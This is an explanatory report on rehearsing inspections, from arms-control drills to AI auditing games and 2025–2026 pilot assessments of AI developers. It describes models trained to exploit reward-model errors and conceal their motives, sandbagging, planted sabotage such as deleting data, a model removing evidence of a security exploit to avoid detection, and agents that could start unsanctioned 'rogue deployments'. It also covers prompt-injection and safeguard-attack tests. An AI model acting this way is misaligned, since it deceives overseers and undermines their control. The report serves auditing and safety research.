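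The agency made these rehearsals unusually realistic. The Americans who played Soviet inspectors spoke Russian and addressed only the escort leaders and interpreters. They used the real site diagrams, followed the treaty's procedures and usually inspected the entire site twice. Controllers criticised each inspection afterwards. Several thousand people who worked with the missiles took part, as did the companies that owned the assembly plants.

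Many of the agency's lessons concerned transport and authority. Once a Soviet team named a site, its escorts had nine hours to get the team there. Commercial flights could not guarantee that, so the agency arranged for air force planes and used them in the exercise. It also found that it owned almost none of the resources it needed. Colonel Robert Yablonski, a senior escort, recalled that the agency had to persuade everyone else to do what the treaty required. He thought it was in the country's interest to make mistakes before the Soviet inspectors arrived.

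The treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988, and the first real inspections began on 1 July. By then nearly all the American inspectors and escorts had been through at least one rehearsal, except for the portal monitoring teams, which were to keep a permanent watch at the gates of a missile factory. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), the agency carried out 245 inspection missions in the first year, but some monitoring instruments were so complex that they caused delays. Rehearsing by walking around a site with a diagram would not have revealed this problem.

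Mock inspections at American bases also could not show how Soviet hosts would behave. According to the agency's history, tension among the inspectors rose as their first trips approached. The Soviet Union held mock inspections at its own sites in the same year. Each side knew it would soon be both inspector and host, which gave both a reason to treat visitors well.

### Nuclear test ban: exercises without a treaty in force

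The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 allows international teams to search the site of a suspected nuclear explosion, but only once the treaty is in force. That cannot happen until 44 named states have ratified it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. The organisation preparing for the treaty has already held large field exercises.

In 2008 the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's Preparatory Commission sent a team to the former Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan to search for traces of a fictional nuclear explosion. The exercise exposed weaknesses in the equipment, the logistics and the way the team decided where to look. The commission revised its procedures, tested the changes in smaller exercises and held a second full exercise in Jordan in 2014. There, inspectors practised inspecting a fictional state, using more of the search techniques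 the treaty permits than they had in 2008.

The two exercises were mock inspections on a national scale. The organisation used them to train people and test equipment, and used the second to check whether it had corrected the faults of the first. The exercises did not affect whether states ratified the treaty, and eighteen years after the one in Kazakhstan, inspectors still have no legal right under the treaty to search a suspected test site.

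### Biological weapons: one set of trials, two conclusions

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. In the 1990s states negotiated a protocol to give it one, and several governments, including Britain's, held trial visits at laboratories and pharmaceutical plants. Supporters of the protocol concluded that managed access worked because visitors could check a declaration by interviewing staff, reading records and comparing the equipment with the site's stated purpose, while the company could keep its commercial secrets.

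The US government drew the opposite conclusion and rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. It argued that a visit to a legitimate plant would prove little, because a fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow a weapon, and a state with a secret programme could hide it elsewhere or clean up before a visit. It also argued that visits would expose companies' processes and the country's biological defence work.

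Dando and Whitby (2025) report a further objection from Donald Mahley, the ambassador who had announced the rejection. In 2010 he called the Chemical Weapons Convention an "albatross" around the neck of the negotiations, because many states had treated it as the model. Chemical inspectors can weigh raw materials and look for a missing tonne, but this check is much weaker in biology because a small sample of a living organism can be grown into a large quantity.

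Both sides could cite the trials because the trials had mainly measured the burden on the host. Supporters were right that they showed an honest company could receive visitors without losing its secrets. The Americans were asking how often a visit would expose a dishonest company. A trial could have measured this only if some hosts had hidden something and the organisers had counted how often the visitors found it. The trials were never followed by binding access.

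### Two trials in company regulation

In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The Board did limited inspections of the four largest firms in 2003, before it had finished registering them and could start its regular programme. Its staff looked at how the firms were managed and reviewed some of their audits.

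The reports, published in 2004, identified errors that the firms had missed in their clients' accounts. One error concerned a rule on when a company must list certain bank debt as short-term, and some clients had to correct their published accounts. Regular compulsory inspections began in 2004. The firms knew these were months away when they cooperated in 2003, which gave them a much stronger incentive than a voluntary pilot normally provides.

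Even after the Board had legal powers, the Chinese authorities blocked it for years from inspecting audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. It gained full access in 2022, after Congress had threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried something closer to an audit of a whole AI developer. It normally reviews medical software product by product, which is slow when companies update their software often. In 2017 it chose nine companies, including Apple, Samsung and Roche, for a precertification pilot. FDA staff would assess how well each company developed and monitored its software overall, and those that did well could get a lighter review of each product.

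The pilot ended in September 2022 and did not become a permanent programme. The FDA explained in its closing report that it lacked the legal authority to put the approach into practice. It still had to apply the ordinary standards to each product, whatever it thought of the company, and too few suitable products had come forward for a proper test. The FDA learned what it might ask for in a new law, but Congress has not passed one. The agency's lawyers could have identified the legal obstacle in 2017 by taking one product from appraisal to approval in a tabletop exercise.

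### Where AI developers differ

#### Secrets that can be copied

AI developers have more reason than the British hosts to worry about what visitors take away, because someone who copies a model's weights has the product itself, whereas an inspector who glimpses a nuclear component has only a memory of it. A rule that the auditor may look but not copy therefore protects developers more.

Some of the older techniques don't transfer to AI audits, however. The British hosts could log off their computers because the inspectors were looking for chemical weapons, but most of an AI auditor's evidence is on the computers. The inspectors could also ignore a covered object that was too small to hold a chemical munition. AI auditors can't rule out small objects in the same way, because a model that took months to train fits on a few portable drives.

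The German two-tier rule is a better guide. The German inspectors did not need the reaction temperature. Similarly, an auditor does not need the training recipe to match the fictional Larkfield's test log to its release record. Like the information barrier, a program running on the developer's machines could compare two sets of weights and report only whether they match, although the auditor would have to trust the program.

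#### Systems that change weekly

The American missile teams worked from fixed site diagrams, but an AI developer may change a model's instructions, filters or tools several times between the auditor's first request and the final report. The German plant is the closest parallel because it could switch products within a week. Its inspectors checked the accounts for the whole previous year and the current year up to the day of the visit, rather than trying to visit at the right moment.

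AI auditors could similarly keep accounts of computing time. Suppose a developer's chips supplied 10 million hours in a quarter, and its declared training runs, tests and customer use account for 9.2 million. The auditors can then ask about the other 800,000 hours. The accounts would not show what the chips had been doing, and they would be only as reliable as the records used to compile them. If a developer rents its chips, the supplier has separate records, but a developer that owns its data centres keeps the records of both the hours supplied and the hours used.

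Random selection would also have to change for AI audits, because a developer could edit a log in seconds after the auditors chose it, whereas the British hosts could not empty a chosen bunker unnoticed. The developer would first have to give the auditors a digital fingerprint of every log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The auditors would then choose which logs to open and check them against the codes. This would expose an altered log but not one that the developer had left off the list. As with the forty zones, auditors who open a fifth of the logs have a one in five chance of finding a single hidden item.

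#### Few experts

The On-Site Inspection Agency prepared its inspectors within months because it could draw on the armed forces and the inspectors mainly needed to know the treaty and recognise missiles. The treaty allowed each side to list up to 200 inspectors at a time, far more than the 36 people in the European Commission's evaluation unit. AI developers employ many of the people who can read a training log and notice what is missing, so outside auditors have often worked for a developer or hope to.

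Expert inspectors also pose a greater risk to the host, because the people best able to test a claim learn the most from the evidence. Britain took this risk seriously enough to put a nuclear scientist on the team that inspected its weapons site. AI developers could do the same in a mock inspection by showing a former engineer from a rival company the records an auditor would see, then asking what the engineer had been able to work out. They would then know which documents to protect, instead of having only a general fear of leaks.

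#### Hosts who can refuse

Britain held its six trials on government property, and the American missile bases belonged to the armed forces, so a minister or a general could order the hosts to cooperate. No government can order a private AI developer to cooperate with a trial inspection. The accounting firms are a closer comparison, because they were private and knew that compulsory inspections were coming. Large developers covered by the Illinois law are in a similar position until January 2028. Developers elsewhere are more like the companies in the FDA's pilot, which could choose to take part without knowing whether any law would follow. Today's embedded assessments are voluntary in the same way.

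## Practice audits on models with planted faults

Trial visits to biological laboratories could not show how often inspectors would detect cheating, because no host had hidden anything. AI researchers can test how often auditors find a hidden fault in a model, because they can plant one. In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a planted fault and keeps the fault secret. Other teams examine the model and write down what they think is wrong with it, and the first team marks their answers. The game is practice for one part of an audit, the examination of the model.

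Unlike an audit of an ordinary model, a practice audit has known answers, because the organisers planted the faults. They can count how many the auditors find and miss and, if they include some models without planted faults, how many false alarms the auditors raise. They can also give teams different tools or access and compare the results.

Scores from these audits are meaningful only if the planted faults stay secret from the auditor. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a test that tried to keep them secret while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited medical prediction models. Astra could only send inputs and read the predictions. The organisers checked beforehand that each flawed model gave output in the same form as its clean version. They also kept every query and looked for attempts to inspect the test software instead of the model.

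### The hidden-objective exercise

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, which most later exercises build on. The planted fault was an objective: to exploit errors in reward models. Companies often train chatbots with these models, which score answers in imitation of human raters. The trainers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, that these errors were real, and trained it to exploit 47 of them.

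The model then exploited the remaining five without being trained to. The only thing linking the 52 behaviours was the model's belief that reward models scored them highly, so the trainers concluded that it had a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. At first the model readily disclosed this objective, which would have let auditors find it quickly, so the trainers taught it never to explain its motives.

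Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. Their access to the model and its training data varied, and one team received no training data. After a period of open investigation, the organisers showed each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its root cause and all other behaviours with the same cause. To answer correctly, a team had to identify errors in reward models as the cause and list the 52 behaviours.

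Three teams succeeded. On the fastest team, one researcher found the decisive training documents in 90 minutes. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into patterns called features, which people can try to label. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the features that became active. One feature responded to text about reward-model errors, which led the team to the documents that had taught the model about those errors.

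Teams also found clues by talking to the model. It put chocolate in a sushi recipe and rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors wrote the opening words of its reply, the model's continuation sometimes revealed that it was avoiding any mention of reward models. These clues suggested a hidden motive but did not reveal the full list of 52 errors. The teams got the list from the training documents or, once they knew what to ask about, from the model itself.

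### What the training data and the weights added

Only the team without training data failed. On its own, this is weak evidence that the data mattered. If data access had made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be that team. Anthropic also warns against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between the teams. The other three teams' successes are more persuasive evidence, because each team's breakthrough was finding the documents.

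This gives auditors an argument that training data count as "reasonably necessary" materials under the Illinois Act, at least where a developer has made claims about its model's objectives. But auditors may need more than a sample, because the revealing documents were a very small part of the data. If one document in 10,000 is revealing, a random sample of 10,000 documents will contain none of them about 37% of the time, and a sample chosen by the developer could be even less likely to include one. Auditors would do better with permission to search the whole collection on the developer's machines. Even that may not be enough, because a real flaw may not come from a few documents that explain it.

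The evidence for giving auditors access to the model's weights is more mixed. The 90-minute success relied on a sparse autoencoder, which requires white-box access because it uses the model's internal activity. Anthropic then tried the same sentence in an ordinary search engine that ranks documents by meaning, and it found the documents equally well.

The model's internals were more useful than its training data for explaining a particular act. When Anthropic searched the training data with a recipe for a chocolate omelette, it found only more recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were for reward-model errors, and by switching these on and off, the researchers could establish that they caused the model to add chocolate. An auditor who has only the data can learn what a model was taught, but may also need the weights to show that a particular lesson caused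 a particular behaviour. Anthropic says the exercise did not settle whether such tools help in real audits.

### Automated auditors

Human auditors can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and there are too few experts to repeat it with new teams. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, also from 2025, replaced them with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. An investigator agent solved the hidden-objective game in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to its first ideas, and when Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the figures may overstate its ability.

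Anthropic built two other agents. One wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers named, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations looking for anything worrying and found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to confirm them.

A single game provides little evidence about other faults, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours are obvious, such as constant flattery, while others appear only in certain settings, such as a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour comes in four versions because the researchers used two methods to plant it, training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour, and two methods to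 train the model not to confess.

An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any of them was right. Some of the results were:

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that wrote varied raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
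| A helper model that got the target to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| A helper model that wrote varied opening words for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushed the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools needs the weights. The tools that do need them helped mainly on the easiest models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. This does not show that auditors can do without the weights, because the agent often made poor use of what it had. In one case, the sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming competitions, a strong hint that the model was cheating on coding tests. The agent missed the hint and kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The honesty tool also misled the agent,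 because models often reported faults they did not have when it was applied.

Organisers of a pilot audit should record what the auditors did with each kind of access. If a team learns nothing from training logs, the logs may be uninformative, or the team may not know how to read them.

How the researchers trained the models affected the agent's success rate more than most of the tools did. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest version of the models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both versions had the same 14 behaviours. On the hardest version, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

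Newer tools have since raised the top score slightly. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) tested an add-on that trains a model to report behaviours it has learned. It scored 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best method in the paper and 58% for the best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' study. Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best current models, so a stronger investigator might do better with the same tools.

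### Clean models and false alarms

Every model in AuditBench has a fault, so the benchmark doesn't penalize auditors for always reporting one. Real auditors will examine models that may have no serious faults. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an automated auditor read the answers of a Llama model with no planted quirk. When the model was instructed not to deny having a goal, the auditor correctly concluded in only 8% of trials that there was no quirk. With two other sets of instructions, it was right about half the time. Its usual mistake under the strictest instructions was to report a vague goal of keeping users engaged, which could plausibly describe most chatbots.

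False alarms matter most when real faults are rare. Suppose an auditor flags 90% of flawed models but also 20% of clean ones. If one model in 20 is flawed, only about 19% of the flagged models will actually be flawed. After several false alarms, a developer may not take a correct finding seriously.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports an exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors could not reliably distinguish benign models from ones that were hiding their abilities.

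Anthropic's staff had more success with less secretive models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it from auditors. They added two benign models for comparison. Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review the results.

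He classified all five models correctly, which coin tosses would do once in 32 attempts. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each of the three sabotaging models and below 50% for each of the two benign ones. Petri on its own exposed only one of the three. It had also flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but these were lost when it averaged and summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which contained other odd behaviour. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

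This game is closer to a rehearsal of a real audit than the others, since it tested an existing procedure and the person who carries it out. It also exposed the summary as a fault in the procedure, one that Anthropic can fix. But the auditor was an employee with the company's own tools, and an outside auditor might not have had the same access or familiarity with Claude. Three saboteurs are also too few to estimate a detection rate. Treutlein and colleagues claim only that the audit can catch a model that doesn't try to hide its sabotage. Subtler sabotage could look like honest mistakes, and a model that recognised the audit might behave well until it was over.

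### Are planted faults too artificial?

Critics can object that a planted fault is easier to find than one that developed over months of ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) provides the best evidence for this. Its researchers compared the internal activity of 33 models, each given extra training for one narrow purpose, with that of the original models. The difference revealed the purpose of the training even when the models were reading unrelated text. An agent that could see the difference identified the purpose far more often than agents that could only chat with the model. The researchers concluded that these traces are "artificially strong" compared with those that realistic training would leave.

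Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may, for this reason, be easier to audit than naturally flawed ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that nobody yet knows whether a tool that helps auditors find planted behaviours will help as much with natural ones.

Planting a fault can also damage the rest of the model, making it a strange test case, though not always an easy one. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 published models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. On average, the models kept 86% of the original model's score for conversation, but only 47% of its score for how natural the written reasoning looked. Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules again with a method that did less damage. One tool that reads words from a model's internal activity worked better on the models whose general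 abilities had recovered most, so in those cases the damage had probably been hiding the fault.

Wang and colleagues also audited 163 versions of a model with planted medical biases, and the pattern did not hold consistently. Models biased by the patient's race revealed more about the bias if they had kept more medical knowledge, while models biased by gender revealed less if they had kept better conversation skills. These are correlations, but they make it hard to correct a score for artificiality, because the error can go in either direction.

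One response is to build better test models. Wang and colleagues recommend training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then moving the weights partway back towards those of the original model. In one example, moving them a fifth of the way back did not weaken the planted bias. Researchers do not yet agree on whether to mix in unrelated training data. *Narrow Finetuning* advises adding as much as possible, to obscure the traces of finetuning. Wang and colleagues found that mixing in ordinary conversations made the models' written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, and they advise against it unless there is another reason to do it.

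Another reply is to draw conclusions mainly from failure. If auditors cannot find an easy planted fault, there is little reason to think they could find a harder natural one, but finding the easy fault does not show whether they could find the harder one. This is a sound use of the games, and it is how Treutlein and colleagues treat their overt saboteurs. It works only if the organisers have good reason to think that the planted fault is easier to find, and the evidence on damaged models makes that less certain. Organisers can reduce the risk of misjudging this by planting the same fault in several ways, as AuditBench does, and reporting the results separately.

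Auditors have used the same methods to find behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic's conversation agent found a "spiritual bliss" state, which the company described in its report on Claude 4. Anthropic later used auditing agents on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, in a joint exercise with OpenAI, to find models cheating their training rewards. According to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a tool that puts a model's internal activity into words helped researchers find that Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes appeared to reason about a grader mentioned in neither the prompt nor its answer. When an early version of Claude Mythos Preview removed the evidence of a security exploit, the tool's output described this as an attempt to avoid detection.

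These cases show that the methods can find some natural faults, but auditors can measure a success rate only on planted ones. Because planted faults are artificial, those rates are better read as results for a particular set of models than as forecasts for real audits.

### What the games leave unrehearsed

An auditing game begins when the organisers hand over a model, but an audit of a developer also has to cover much of what happens before the handover and elsewhere in the company. The teams in these games did not need to check that they had received the right model, because the organisers had no reason to substitute another. They read no board minutes or incident reports, and the games involved no attempts to steal the weights and no manager who had overruled a safety team. An excellent score would be evidence that the auditors can investigate a model, but not that they would notice that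 the fictional Larkfield had tested one checkpoint and released another.

Organisers could plant faults in these areas too. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a test of false records. Its 25 auditors tried to tell sabotaged research projects from honest ones and did little better than chance. Company audits also rely on other kinds of documents, and none of the exercises described here used forged minutes or a staged interview.

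To test document checks, the organisers could prepare twenty Larkfield release files and alter the checkpoint number in some of them. To test interviewing, they could brief several actors to play the engineer who ran the safety tests. Some would tell the truth, and others would conceal that a manager had stopped a test early. The auditors would report which accounts they doubted and why, and the organisers would count both the lies the auditors caught and the honest engineers they accused. To test security checks, the organisers could set up a network with an account that still works after its owner has left the company.

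Such tests would be cheaper than training 56 models, but realistic ones are hard to write. Invented company records will probably be too tidy, so a single contradiction will stand out. A volunteer developer could supply genuine records with the names and secrets removed, and the organisers could alter a few. They would have to keep the altered copies apart from the originals and tell the auditors about every alteration before anyone wrote a report on the real company.

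## Pilots of AI assessment from 2025 to mid-2026

Alongside these games, governments, companies and nonprofits have tried assessing real products and, in a few cases, the companies behind them.

| Exercise | When | Who examined what | Who published the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First joint exercise of the safety institutes | October–November 2024 | Three institutes tested an open model | The institutes' network |
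| Global AI Assurance Pilot | February–May 2025 | 16 testing firms tested the applications of 17 organisations | The organisers, in Singapore |
| OpenAI's work with the US and UK institutes | May–August 2025 | The institutes attacked OpenAI's safeguards and one of its products | OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's mutual evaluation | June–July 2025 | Each company tested the other's released models | Each company, for its own tests |
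| Review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report | August–October 2025 | METR checked Anthropic's argument about two models | METR, after Anthropic had read the text |
| Four-company pilot | February–March 2026 | METR assessed the agents that four developers used internally | METR |
| Hugging Face investigation | July–August 2026 | Three outside researchers studied an incident at OpenAI | The researchers, after OpenAI's redactions |

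### What the safety institutes learned by testing together

Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models, and these institutes belong to an international network. In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with public weights, so they didn't need Meta to give them access. They wanted to learn how to test a model together rather than to discover anything about Llama, so they used well-known tests that good models already nearly pass.

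Two teams tested a model on the same school mathematics problems and showed it the same worked examples. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, Singapore's team first got a score of 89.9%, while the American team got 96.4%. The American team estimated its margin of error at half a point, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The teams found the cause only when they shared their code and logs. They had set different limits on how long the model could reason and used different rules for picking out its final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

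An auditor who reran the fictional Larkfield's hacking tests with different code could find a similar gap and accuse an honest developer. Averaging ten runs would not help, because the same error would affect all ten. The auditor would need Larkfield's code and logs as well as its model. The institutes also discussed having testers record their methods before they start.

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a second exercise, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A single AI model judged the answers. In the third exercise, the institutes used two judge models and left their verdicts off the human annotators' sheet to avoid influencing the annotators. Participants had asked for this change after the second exercise.

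*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which covered agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained an instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger.

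The two agents passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. These figures are hard to interpret because an agent could fail through incompetence. On harmless tasks with a hidden risk, the testers failed an agent if it refused or could not operate its tools. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of harmless tasks. Some tools also behaved differently from the real software they imitated. In a few cases, agents noticed that the setting was artificial. One made up personal data for a fake identity while advising the user to be responsible with "such simulations".

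The results for the judges matter more to auditors, who will need AI models to read long records of what agents did. Depending on the language, the better judge disagreed with human annotators on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the annotators. In one task, the agent had to move money from stolen accounts, and both judges classified the request as harmless. Auditors who read only the records that a lenient judge flags will not see the faults in the records it passed, so they should also read a random sample of those.

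The European AI Office was one of three members that ran the exercise's cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). This gave its staff practice in testing agents about a year before the Office could enforce the AI Act against model providers. But all the participants were public bodies, so the Office could not practise demanding access from a reluctant company.

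### Singapore's pilot for businesses

The Global AI Assurance Pilot covered companies that use AI models rather than those that train them. The AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit owned by Singapore's media and technology regulator, paired organisations that had built applications on generative AI with specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the application had to be in use or being prepared for use, and an outside firm had to test the whole application, not only the model inside it.

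Another rule limited the pilot to technical testing, which left out a large part of an audit: checking whether a company had followed its own procedures. The pilot also provides little evidence of how a frontier developer would behave. A developer racing to release a model has more mixed motives than a hospital, which has good reason to want an outsider to find a chatbot's faults before relying on it.

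The organisers published their report and 17 case studies on 29 May 2025, less than four months after the launch, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*. They concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB).

Unlike the FDA's precertification pilot, this one led to a lasting programme, which needed no new legal powers because it was voluntary. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the organisers drafted voluntary guidelines on four risks, including made-up answers and data leaks. On 7 July 2025 they opened the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which still matches companies with testers (*Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, 2026).

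### OpenAI and two government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute received prototypes of the safeguards, versions of OpenAI's models without some guardrails, and internal policy guidance on biological misuse. It could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI switched off some protections during the tests so that the institute could examine one layer at a time.

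The two teams met about once a week until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses and attacked the safeguards again after OpenAI changed them. In July the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then showed that it could take over the session by combining them with a trick on the model. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

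This arrangement was good for finding and fixing faults. It also gives later auditors a precedent, because a developer that has shown outsiders its monitors' reasoning cannot easily claim that doing so is impossible. But most of what the public knows about the results comes from OpenAI. The company reports that Britain's AI Security Institute considers the safeguards substantially stronger. The institute's own post, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, confirms that it had in-depth access and then refers readers to the companies' websites. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, does the same. An auditor would have to publish its own conclusions, including any the company disliked.

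### Two rivals test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models through their public APIs, and each company relaxed some filters that would have blocked the tests. They exchanged results before publishing on 27 August to avoid serious misunderstandings. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in tests of whether models make things up.

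Anthropic and OpenAI did not have equal access to each other's models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that Anthropic could not use any test that depends on a model's private reasoning text. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's most advanced reasoning model at the time, because its testing software did not work with the interface o3-pro required. OpenAI (2025), by contrast, could quote Claude's reasoning in its report, including a case where Claude recognised a trick, resolved not to reveal a password and then revealed it.

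Each company also used tests it had developed on its own models. OpenAI replayed conversations that people had written while attacking particular OpenAI models. Claude did well on these, but it may have other weaknesses that they did not test. Anthropic used Claude to score the conversations in its main test. Claude did not see which model it was scoring, except when a model identified itself. Both companies warned readers not to treat the scores as exact comparisons.

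OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about how much work the tests had been. OpenAI called them straightforward to run overall, though it wanted more standardised software. Bowman and colleagues wrote that direct coordination takes substantial logistical effort, and expected it to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing. They preferred to publish tests for anyone to use. Anthropic may have found the work harder partly because its staff had to review many long simulated conversations. An auditor with several clients would have to deal with the lack of standardised software at every company.

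### METR checks Anthropic's argument

Later in 2025 Anthropic tried something closer to an audit, in which an outsider checked its written case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, described the work as practice for duties that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose.

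METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October. METR read the unredacted report, an internal critique of it and some of the underlying test data. It also gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny. Two of these were that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability and that its written reasoning had not been trained to look innocent. METR had first used such a checklist with OpenAI that summer, when evaluating GPT-5.

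Anthropic had attested that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure is a concern because a model that is penalized for writing down a bad intention may learn to stop writing it down. When METR asked for the evidence behind the attestation, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The error would not have come to light without METR's request, but there is no sign that the company meant to mislead anyone.

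METR could not check the other answers as closely. It had no way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models. It was allowed to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers and compare their accounts with those answers, but it had interviewed only one by publication. If one in five of the relevant employees knew an answer was wrong and would say so, interviewing one at random would miss the error 80% of the time, and interviewing ten would miss it about 11% of the time. Anthropic found interviewees by asking for volunteers, who may not be typical, although METR could also approach other employees.

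The publication terms were stricter than in the earlier pilots but fairly clear. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic read the review before publication, but Anthropic made no changes. METR also commented publicly on what Anthropic had removed from its own report. METR judged the cuts small and justified, and persuaded Anthropic to describe some of the missing evidence in general terms. Illinois auditors could do the same when developers redact their reports. Readers of METR's review can see the checklist's questions but not Anthropic's answers.

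METR agreed that the risk was very low but criticised parts of the argument. For example, Anthropic had cited the hidden-objective game as evidence that its auditors could catch a misaligned model. METR replied that catching such a broad and easily triggered behaviour is weak evidence that they could catch subtler ones. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues, while the published version listed 12, in part because Anthropic had corrected its report before then. The corrections improved the report, but readers cannot see what the company originally claimed. Auditors could publish a list of the claims that a developer changed after the auditors questioned them.

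When METR (2026) reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6, it saw five passages that the public version leaves out and received answers to more than two dozen questions. For a later report on the risks of automated research, METR (2026) published two versions of its review. The second covered changes that Anthropic was expected to make, and METR promised a third if the final text differed in ways that affected its opinion. Auditors need a rule for when to update their reviews if the document keeps changing.

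### From one report to four companies

METR's early-2026 pilot covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time. The companies gave METR access to their internal models, along with non-public information about how staff used those models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

METR asked whether agents had the ability and motive to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. It also studied incidents the companies had reported privately. A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic to test the software that monitors its agents.

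METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected the danger to grow within months. It thinks regular assessments of a whole company are more promising than those of single models at release.

The pilot still relied on what the companies chose to say. For example, they stated that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible, which the 2025 checklist had also covered. A company that looks for incidents carelessly will also have fewer to report privately and may appear safer. METR had already advised Anthropic in 2025 to put more effort into recording incidents and to share them with reviewers. METR's progress report is addressed partly to donors, so its description of the project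 as the most rigorous assessment of its kind deserves some caution.

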